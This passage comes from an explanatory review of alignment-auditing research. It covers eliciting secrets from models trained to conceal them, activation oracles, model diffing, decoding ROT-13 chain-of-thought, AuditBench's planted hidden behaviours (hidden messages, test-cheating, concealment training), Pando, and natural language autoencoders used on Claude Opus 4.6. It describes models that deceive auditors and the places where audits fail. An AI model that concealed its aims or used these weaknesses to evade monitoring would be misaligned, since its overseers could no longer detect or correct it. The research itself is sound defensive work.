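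The auditor was a language model smaller than the one it examined. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given one exchange with the examined model and the output of one elicitation technique. It had one guess at the secret, or five for the encoded instruction. The test therefore measures whether a technique brings out the secret in a usable form, but not whether an auditor would have looked for it without being told to.

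### The logit lens and other ways to turn activations into words

The logit lens takes the calculation that turns a model's last layer into next-token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer:

z = W · norm(h(ℓ, j))

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σₛ exp(z(s))

Here h(ℓ, j) is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position j, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step. W, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score z(t) measures how well the rescaled activations match the row for token t, and the second line turns the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The auditor sees the most probable tokens, which may include a word the model is about to suppress.

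A close relative of the lens skips the final conversion and looks for the tokens whose input vectors are most similar to the activations. Cywiński and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which can return hundreds of active features. They ranked these with a score that favours rare ones:

score(f) = average activation of f × log(1 / d(f))

The density d(f) is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. If two features have equal activation, one that is active on 1% of text scores almost seven times as high as one active on half of it. The auditor received either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens closest to them.

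### Which technique won

Auditors of the hidden-objective model had already used two of the black-box techniques, prefilling and having the model write the user's turn. Here the prefill was a phrase such as "My secret is:". In the user's turn, the model had to complete the user's guess at the secret after the assistant had refused to reveal it. A third technique, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the prompt with examples of an assistant giving away secrets.

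The results below are for prompts that demanded the secret outright. Results for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. Results for the encoded instruction are similarity scores, out of 100, between the true instruction and the best of five guesses.

| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
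| Logit lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| SAE feature tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Answers with noise added to the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Prefill | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Model writes the user's guess | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Having the model write the user's guess worked best on all three secrets, but it succeeded only 7.2% of the time for the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed that one English word, and asking for it in another language notably improved the results.

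White-box techniques did worse partly because a model can refuse a direct demand without using its secret, so the activations may not contain it. This effect was largest for the secret word. When the model was given ordinary requests, such as for a hint, the auditor guessed the word about 85% of the time with tokens from the activations, compared with 42% from the exchange alone. For the other two secrets, ordinary requests brought little or no improvement. With SAE descriptions, the auditor guessed the gender 85% of the time, about as often as after a direct demand. On the encoded instruction, every white-box technique scored lower than it had with direct demands, and guesses made with the logit lens or SAE descriptions were slightly worse than guesses from the exchange alone. No single tool was best for all three secrets, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which to trust.

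Black-box techniques may also have done better because these models concealed their secrets weakly. The models had learned to keep the secret when speaking as the assistant, and the two most successful techniques get around that. In the copy of the hidden-objective model, similar techniques almost never worked after more thorough concealment training. Cywiński and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for models that keep secrets more robustly, and note that a longer conversation might have revealed the secrets without any special technique.

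Wang and colleagues found that black-box audits of the medical models with planted biases succeeded more often when a model tended to state its bias (a correlation of 0.79). All three white-box tools they tried helped with racial bias, but one of them, steering, made the auditor less successful with age bias. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026), researchers led both black-box and white-box audits to confident wrong answers.

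### Activation oracles: asking questions about activations

The logit lens can return only single tokens, and SAE features need labels. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. An activation oracle is thus a kind of activation explainer. It works as follows:

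1. The auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and records its activations at one layer.
2. The auditor writes a question for the oracle, preceded by the layer's number and one placeholder for each recorded activation vector.
3. Near the start of the oracle's own processing, the software adds each recorded vector v to the oracle's activation h at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle answers the question in words.

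The addition follows a simple rule:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Dividing v by its length |v| keeps only its direction, and multiplying by |h| gives it the same length as the oracle's own activation. Vectors of very different sizes, including differences between two models' activations, can then go into the oracle without further adjustment.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model the suspect was made from. It was trained on about a million examples of three kinds of task. In the first, it answers questions about a hidden system prompt, such as what tone the assistant has to take. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after those whose activations were recorded, which works with any text and needs no labels. All the activations used in training came from the original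 model, not a finetuned one.

The oracles still got secrets out of finetuned models. The oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box technique. It scored 59% against 52% on the encoded instruction, and it also did better on gender. It matched or beat the best black-box technique on two of the three secrets, but on the encoded instruction it did far worse than having the model write the user's guess, which scored 97%. Karvonen and colleagues tried two hand-written questions for each secret and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts, so knowing what to look for helped them a little.

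Such an explainer might merely reconstruct the text that the suspect model has just read. To test for this, the researchers finetuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, ran them on a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. Untrained copies of the open models answered about 5% of these questions correctly, the trained oracles about 14%, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku 35%. The answers were not in the prompt, so the oracles must have been reading something that the finetuning had added, but they missed most of the details.

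Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracles on emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways, such as saying it wants to take over the world. They created six finetuned models by training each of two models separately on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice and bad medical advice. For each one, they gave the oracle the difference between the finetuned and original models' activations, and an agent turned the oracle's answer into a hypothesis. The hypotheses received an average grade of about 2 out of 5, the same as for an earlier white-box method and slightly better than for black-box agents.

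On that scale, a 2 means the agent named the subject of the finetuning, such as risky finance, and higher grades require noticing that something is wrong with the model. The result is little evidence about whether the agent can detect broad misalignment, because half of the training data was ordinary chat and only one of the six models became broadly misaligned. The agent may not have been able to earn a higher grade on the other five.

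The oracles also often give wrong answers, and they usually answer even with little evidence because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. An auditor therefore has to confirm each answer another way. AuditBench has since tested activation oracles as one of several tools for an investigator agent, and Anthropic has used another kind of explainer, the natural language autoencoder, on Claude Opus 4.6.

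### Comparing activations before and after finetuning

Comparing two versions of a model is called model diffing. It suits audits because most of what a model does was there before the training that caused the fault, and subtracting the earlier version removes much of it. The white-box method that the activation oracle equalled comes from Minder and colleagues' *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where it is named the Activation Difference Lens. For position j in a text, at the middle layer, the researchers computed:

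δ(j) = average over texts of [h(j) in the finetuned model − h(j) in the original model]

The texts had nothing to do with the finetuning, and j ran over the first five tokens. The researchers then extracted information from δ in two ways:

- Decoding: they applied the logit lens to δ. They also used Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and records which token the model produces. Patchscope gave the clearer results.
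- Steering: they added a multiple of δ to the finetuned model's activations while it answered 20 everyday requests, using the largest multiple that left the text coherent. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model finetuned on risky financial advice urged the reader to triple the risk.

Minder and colleagues gave an investigator agent the decoded tokens and the steered answers, but no hint about the subject of the finetuning. The agent could send up to five prompts to both models before describing what the finetuning had been for. Across 33 models, it got at least the broad subject right for 91%, and for 82% when it could send no prompts. An agent without the activation evidence did so for only 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts.

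An answer as vague as "culinary instruction" could count as naming the correct broad subject for a model that had learned specific false facts about cakes. The success rates were 30% and 1% for a grade of at least 4 out of 5, which required much more detail. Every model in the test had been through narrow finetuning, so there is no false positive rate to compare with the 91%.

### Isolating the main direction of the weight change

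An auditor with both versions of a model can also compare the weights themselves. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented in 2026, starts from the difference ΔW between a finetuned and an original weight matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, writes any such matrix as a sum of simple parts in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

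Each part responds to one direction v in its input, writes one direction u to its output, and has strength σ. The method keeps only the first part. For a two-by-two matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it would keep the 3 and drop the 1. Adding what is left to the original weights gives:

W′ = W(original) + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The aim is to separate a planted behaviour from the training that taught the model to hide it. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that keeping only the largest directions of the weight difference between a model and its earlier version can preserve the behaviour while discarding the training against confession. A related post, *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, uses the largest directions to monitor a model live and reports near-perfect detection of when a planted backdoor is in use.

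Across the 56 AuditBench models, the weight method did much better than earlier methods when researchers had planted the behaviour by training on synthetic documents, but little better than the baseline when they had trained on example conversations. The method therefore helped most on the document-trained models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had already found easier to audit when they built the benchmark.

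The same work proposes a black-box counterpart called adversarial decoding, which compares the two models' scores for each possible next token and amplifies the differences. This brings out words the finetuned model would otherwise almost never produce. It performed about as well as the weight method. An auditor who lacks the original model can use a reference model with a safety prompt instead.

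### Comparing only the answers

It is unclear how much of this machinery auditors need. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding differences in what models write. Both start from the models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, a language model lists how each pair of answers differs, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. In the other, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder reads the answers, and the features active more often on one model's answers become hypotheses about how the models differ.

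The simple method and the SAE method did about equally well at predicting differences in new answers and at finding interesting differences, but the simple method described behaviour more usefully. Comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for instance, it reported that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe characters and hyphens. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Kempf and colleagues did not test either method against the comparison of weights, so their result doesn't show that a simple method would do as well as comparing weights.

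Both methods found that a model finetuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although this showed up in only 3.4% of the answer pairs. But both missed the hidden assumption in one of Cywiński and colleagues' gender models, and instead reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the finetuning. Auditors in the original study guessed the gender almost every time with the best technique, but they knew that gender was the secret. In the new test, the methods were run without that hint, and the model never stated its assumption in its replies to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

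An earlier version of a model can also help to interpret answers in which nothing looks wrong. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, told a chat model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do with too much change from a cashier. Amram removed any answers that looked suspicious and gave the rest to the base model, the version from before chat training. For an answer x to a question q, he calculated:

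Λ(x) = log P(x | description A, q) − log P(x | description B, q)

P is the probability the base model assigns to the answer when it follows a given description of the assistant. In description A, the assistant secretly wanted to harm the user, and in description B, it simply replied to messages. A Λ of 0.7 would mean that the answer was about twice as likely under A. One answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers.

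The total separated the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94. When given both possible system prompts and asked which assistant had written each answer, GPT-4.1 reached only 0.48 and the chat model itself 0.36. Amram's method needs no access to the suspect model's internals, but the auditor must supply the right descriptions to compare. The secret came from an instruction, so it is unclear whether a motive acquired in training would affect harmless answers in a similar way.

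### Recovering encoded reasoning

If a model began to reason in a code that people cannot read, an auditor might still be able to translate it from the activations. Fang and Marks tested this in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025). They finetuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet ("Paris" becomes "Cnevf"). The model still answered in English, and it got 72% of 50 multi-step questions right. One question required it to identify the first American woman in space, recall her state of birth and name that state's capital.

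Anyone who recognises ROT-13 can decode it easily, but the researchers wanted a method that would work without knowing the code or having access to the original model. They applied the logit lens to each token of the encoded reasoning. In the middle-to-late layers, the most probable token was often the English word the model was spelling in code. The match was best around layer 58.

To recover a whole transcript, Fang and Marks took the most probable token at each position, dropped repeated words, and kept only tokens that the lens predicted with enough confidence. This produced broken but recognisable text, such as "question asking for capital city state". A small language model rewrote the text as a paragraph, and a larger one compared the paragraph with the true reasoning. The confidence threshold significantly improved the match, and they report substantial accuracy in reconstructing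 complete transcripts.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to auditing a model with an unreadable chain of thought, but the model suited the method. It had learned the cipher from encoded versions of ordinary English reasoning, through light finetuning that may have left its internal processing in English largely intact. A code that arose during reinforcement learning might be more complex and not correspond to English words. Fang and Marks list this as a limitation.

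OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is readable rather than encoded, but often leaves out what matters. Fang and Marks's method translates reasoning token by token, so it has little to translate when a model writes almost no reasoning. An auditor could still apply the logit lens to the activations behind the final answer, but Fang and Marks did not test that.

### Faults that arose in broad training

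Most of these results come from narrowly finetuned models, and the traces may not exist in other models. If every finetuning text is about cakes, a model can predict those texts better by representing cakes all the time, even at the first token of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the finetuned model's activations along δ with the original model's values. All three models became worse at predicting the finetuning texts. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace were a form of overfitting.

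Broad training has no such constant subject. Suppose a model learns to cheat on impossible coding tasks during months of reinforcement learning on thousands of problems. Nothing in that training would lead it to represent cheating while it reads the opening words of a news article, and δ would mix together everything else the training changed. The largest direction of the weight change might reflect better coding in general. Minder and colleagues found minimal traces or none after the kind of broad finetuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. Finetuning on a wider domain left weaker traces that were still partly readable.

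Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer some of the little evidence on faults that nobody planted. Their method needs no earlier version of the model. The auditor finetunes the suspect model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but updates only a small random share of the weights that finetuning would normally change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more readily than one that has to learn it from scratch. The researchers measure this as:

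R = behaviour score after limited finetuning / behaviour score after full finetuning

They tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. The model showed no sign of this on their ordinary test prompts, and earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered it. With 5% of the weights updated, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the automated search had failed to find. The method also distinguished Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models of similar size that do not.

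The share of weights matters a great deal, because the model learns nothing if it is too small and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large. The auditor must also suspect a particular behaviour before writing examples of it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

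## AuditBench: thirteen tool sets tested on 56 models

Earlier comparisons of auditing tools used only a few planted behaviours, and a tool that worked well on one was often poor on another. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on more of them. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, made four models with each one, and had an investigator agent audit all 56 models with 13 sets of tools. The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour but had no hint about what kind.

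### Two ways to plant a behaviour

All the models play an invented assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain settings. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when its task appears to be generating artificial data.

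The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- Demonstrations: they instructed a version of Claude to act out the behaviour and trained Llama to imitate its side of 3,000 such conversations, along with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Documents: they generated 40,000 texts about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and trained Llama on those. At this stage the model has seen no conversation that contains the behaviour, but it acts as the texts describe when a prompt tells it that it is PRISM-4.

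Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a March 2026 summary that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and demonstration-trained models on about 9%.

To make the models conceal more, the researchers had an automated attacker draw confessions out of a Claude model playing PRISM-4, and had another model rewrite the answers to reveal nothing. Imitation training taught the Llama models to copy the rewritten answers, while contrastive training, using Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also taught them to avoid the original confessions. KTO cut the confession rates to about 2% and 1%. Both kinds of training included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour so that the models would not lose it. Each behaviour therefore exists in four versions, one for each combination of planting method and concealment training.

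### The investigator agent and its tools

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. With every tool set, it can chat with the suspect model, ask follow-up questions and add to the suspect model's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to ten guesses, and a judge model checks whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool set, for a total of 896 runs per tool set.

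Chat alone is the baseline. Each of the other 12 tool sets adds one tool to it:

- Four plain black-box tools: prefilling, having the model write the user's turn, having it continue raw text with no chat format, and reading the 50 most suspicious transcripts from a Petri audit.
- Three helper-model tools, which automate the first three of these. A second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, following a hint from the investigator if there is one, and the tool returns all the answers at once.
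- Five white-box tools: sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, logit lens tokens, activation oracle answers and two kinds of steering. Honesty steering pushes the model's activations towards those of an honest answer. Prefill steering pushes them towards those that follow a prefill designed to draw out a confession.

The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools report on the model's activations for a fixed set of 50 questions. Their raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers added filters, such as one that drops SAE features tracking only grammar.

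### Success rates

| Tool added to chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User's turn with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Chat alone quite reliably revealed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond emotionally with the user, because the models show these in ordinary answers. Prefilling, user turns and text completion added nothing until a helper model wrote the prompts.

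Petri's average is low, but its effect varied by behaviour. With Petri transcripts, the agent caught a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. It caught a tendency to withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Petri's standard instructions mostly set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours resemble.

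How the researchers had trained a model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with imitation training, the easiest group, and in 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with contrastive training, the hardest. The white-box tools helped only with the easiest group:

| Planting method | Concealment training | Average of the five white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
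|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Documents | Contrastive | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | Less than 1 point apart |
| Demonstrations | Contrastive | 3.8 points lower |

The best tool's success rate depended even more on the planting method. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with imitation training and 82.6% on those with contrastive training. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the 28 demonstration-trained models.

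Document-trained models are probably easier to audit because they were trained on descriptions of their own behaviour. Without the chat format, such a model can produce similar text, which describes the behaviour. Marks had suspected the same of the hidden-objective model. A demonstration-trained model was trained mostly on examples of the behaviour, so an auditor has to elicit it and then recognise it. Models that learn a fault from rewards aren't given documents describing it, so the results on demonstration-trained models look more relevant to real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their four versions best matches future models, and advise testing tools on all of them.

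Szablewski and colleagues point out a weakness in the comparison between planting methods: AuditBench does not adjust the models so that each version of a behaviour appears equally often. If one planting method produced stronger behaviour, the agent would have had more to notice. In their own suite of three harmless quirks, where the versions did match, no planting method was consistently easiest to read across quirks. However, one set of document-trained models mentioned submarines so readily that an agent with no special tools could often guess the quirk, and the researchers left that set out of their main results.

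### Two behaviours that chat alone missed

One AuditBench model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the document-trained version with imitation training, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features. Features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government were active on the fixed questions, although the questions had nothing to do with those subjects. The agent then asked about AI policy until the model showed its bias.

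Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs, and prefilling and text completion with a helper each did so in 15. This model was one of 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools, so the success rates may be somewhat inflated.

Another model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone because it had no reason to claim to be an Anthropic researcher. No white-box tool helped. But when the helper tool had the model write the user's messages, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as researchers from different companies and compared the answers. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained version, both with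 imitation training.

The demonstration-trained version revealed its trigger even though the training that planted the behavior used only the assistant's messages. Apparently it had learned something about who the users in those conversations were. An auditor can use this technique without a specific suspicion, but it works only if the trigger appears in what users write.

### Why good evidence often went unused

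Some tools produced evidence of the planted behaviour but did not help the agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured a tool's evidence without the agent in two ways. In the first, a model received all of the tool's output in a single prompt and made ten guesses at the behaviour. In the second, a judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. The researchers then counted the models for which at least 10% of the output was strong evidence. The second test is easier to pass, because recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence.

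Transcripts of the investigations suggest three causes:

1. The agent underuses good tools. When it had plain text completion, it never used it in two thirds of runs. The helper version reliably brought out certain behaviours in document-trained models, but the agent with the plain version found those same behaviours in only about 15% of runs. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.
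2. Noisy tools distract it. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it spent questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never considered otherwise. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated them.
3. It struggles to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. The SAE tool reported features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. For another model, which becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, Petri's summaries described exactly that, and the agent reported flattery.

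The helper tools largely remove the first cause, because a single call produces up to 100 varied prompts that the agent doesn't have to think of itself. That may explain much of their lead over the plain versions. A white-box tool of equal quality could score lower because its output is harder to interpret.

The gap also depends on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it may narrow as agents improve, and a more capable model than Haiku 4.5 might have understood the programming features. The AuditBench rates therefore measure how well each tool works when one small model uses it, and the ranking could change with a better model.

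### How training methods distort the test

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a fault in AuditBench's models that nobody had planted. They had a model search 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for behaviour other than the planted kind, and it found that some models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts sampled, almost all of them from models with contrastive training. They traced the fault to a mistake in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the pairs contained a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the rate of flagged answers fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few that remained were false alarms.

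Reading transcripts was enough to catch this fault because it was frequent and easy to see. Model organisms can easily acquire extra faults like this one, which might have made the contrastive models easier or harder to audit.

Sheshadri and colleagues then compared three of the retrained models with the original Llama. The three kept 95.4% of its performance on instruction-following tests, but they sometimes invented facts, such as how many parameters PRISM-4 has, or went off topic.

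AuditBench's demonstration-trained models combine direct imitation with an equal amount of ordinary chat. Wang and colleagues would advise against both choices. In their medical models, planting a bias by direct imitation reduced medical accuracy much more than planting it by preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also advise against mixing in ordinary chat without a specific need. In all six of their comparisons, the mixture made the model's reasoning easier to tell from the original model's, because the model picked up the style of the added text. Training on one chat collection, for example, raised the share of reasoning that used bullet points from 1.5% to 11.1%.

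Wang and colleagues' remedy is to blend the trained weights with the original ones:

W′ = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(trained)

At q = 1 the model is fully trained, and at q = 0 it is the original. In one model with an age bias, keeping 80% of the change (q = 0.8) left the bias as strong as before, with about three in four answers biased. At 60% or less, the bias became too weak. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning moved back towards the original's. Benchmark developers could therefore undo some of the damage with little effort, although Wang and colleagues warn that someone could overfit to these measures of realism.

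A model can closely resemble its original and still have a fault that takes an unrealistic form. Szablewski and colleagues tested a more realistic method on OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. They repeated its original preference training with part of the data altered to contain a quirk, so the model learned the quirk along with its ordinary skills. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on average, compared with 41.1% for all the directly trained models. Steering also did poorly on the models trained this way, but the logit lens did not always do worse on them than on the directly trained ones.

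AuditBench contains no models of this kind, because all of its behaviours came from further training of a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than ones whose faults arose more diffusely. This is a particular concern for the white-box tools, which beat chat only on the easiest group.

Distillation trains a fresh model on a quirky model's answers, which takes fewer resources than repeating the original training. When the quirky model had learned its quirk through preference training, oracles identified the quirk in only 6.0% of attempts on the distilled models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a distilled model doesn't inherit traces of the unnatural data that first taught the quirk. They recommend testing every tool on models built by many methods, with each quirk appearing equally often under each method.

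### Pando: when the model's own explanation is the rival

A white-box tool may also get credit for finding something an auditor could have learned by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training models to explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all. Each of the 720 small models, all made from Google's Gemma 2 2B, had a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision. For example, a model might see ten properties of a car and decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depended on only one to four of them. The false explanations named properties that played no part in the rule.

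The auditor sees ten decisions and the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new cases. The score is the percentage of the model's own decisions that it predicts correctly:

| What the auditor saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation, drawn out by prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
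| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The columns show training conditions, and the auditor read the model's explanation only in the second row. Reading the explanations beat every white-box tool when they were true, but only gradient methods helped when they were absent or false. Gradient methods estimate how much a small change to a given part of the input would shift the model's output between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching is a refined version of these methods.

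Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any tool can add. If an auditor makes the best possible use of everything available, then:

gain in accuracy from the tool ≤ √(½ I)

I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the case, the ten decisions and the explanation. Its unit is the nat, which is based on natural logarithms. With I = 0.02, the gain can be at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

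The other tools failed because they mostly showed which properties were present in the input, whether or not the model used them. In an analysis of 80 car-buying models, which property was being scored explained 46.8% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether the rule used that property explained only another 2.3%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3.4% and 55.5%. Similarly, if a tool showed that a lending model represents an applicant's age, an auditor could wrongly conclude that age affects the model's decisions.

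Even the gain from relevance patching is modest. A simple program with no access to the model's internals, which assumed only that the rule was a decision tree, scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions, though auditors could rarely make that assumption in practice. Relevance patching was also much better at identifying which properties mattered. Without explanations, it raised F1, a combined measure of correct and wrongly named properties, from 61.6% to 78.4%. Zhong and colleagues then let an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 improvements, which added only another one or two points of accuracy.

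Pando's models have their own defects, so the benchmark may understate what the logit lens can do on an undamaged model. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the car-buying models with no explanation training. The models' chat quality was 85.7% of the original Gemma's, and the naturalness of their reasoning was 46.7%, where 100% would mean that a judge could not tell it from the original's. They then retrained the models on the same rules with preference pairs, which restored much of both. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, though this is a correlation in very small models.

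### Have white-box tools earned their cost?

In a comment on Sheshadri and colleagues' post announcing AuditBench, one reader argued that the results were "a meaningful negative update" on interpretability for auditing. The concealment training targeted only what a model says under questioning, not what tools can read from its activations. The reader had therefore expected white-box tools to hold up better than black-box ones, but both lost about the same amount of effectiveness. The reader still thought white-box tools were fairly likely to help detect a model with coherent hostile aims, but knew of no strong evidence for this. The reader also complained that the paper did not present the result as a big surprise, even in its discussion.

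A second reader agreed but thought the result was mainly evidence against the current tools, because white-box methods are a very broad class and researchers have explored little of it. The results on Pando give this argument some support, because the gradient methods that worked there were not among AuditBench's tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than the first reader. They write that white-box tools can complement prompting on some models, and that any technique needs a lot of development before an agent can use it well. On the easiest group, activation oracles and prefill steering each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

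Auditing through chat alone was also hard to beat. According to a reader who had spoken to the researchers, this was because the concealment training worked on many behaviours but failed completely on others, ten guesses make success fairly easy, and models struggle to hide a behaviour from unfamiliar prompts and prefills. A white-box tool can add little if a model already reveals the behaviour in ordinary conversation.

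The objection holds for AuditBench as it stands. An auditor with these tools and this investigator agent would do better to vary the prompts than to read activations. But a drop in the agent's success doesn't mean that the activations contained less evidence, since a noisy tool can distract the agent from useful questions. Prompting didn't solve the hardest cases either. On demonstration-trained models with contrastive training, 9 of the 12 added black-box and white-box tools did worse than chat alone, and the best of the 12 gained only 2.1 percentage points.

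## Claude Opus 4.6: activations described in plain language

AuditBench's investigator agent often failed to interpret the output of its white-box tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is an activation explainer that describes each activation in a few short paragraphs of English, so its output needs less interpretation. Anthropic used one to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in early 2026. Nobody had planted a fault in Opus 4.6, so any fault the NLA found had arisen in ordinary training.

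The chain of thought was a poorer source of evidence about Opus 4.6 than about Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, when the model pursued a harmful side task in SHADE-Arena, its reasoning mentioned that task in 26% of cases, down from 74% for Opus 4.5.

The system card calls the tool an activation oracle, but unlike the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, it describes the activation without being given a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) later set out the method and introduced its present name.

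### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, both copied from the one under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone:

1. The software records an activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and scales it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one placeholder in the prompt, the software inserts h, multiplied by a constant, where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
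3. The reconstructor reads z inside another fixed prompt. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from.
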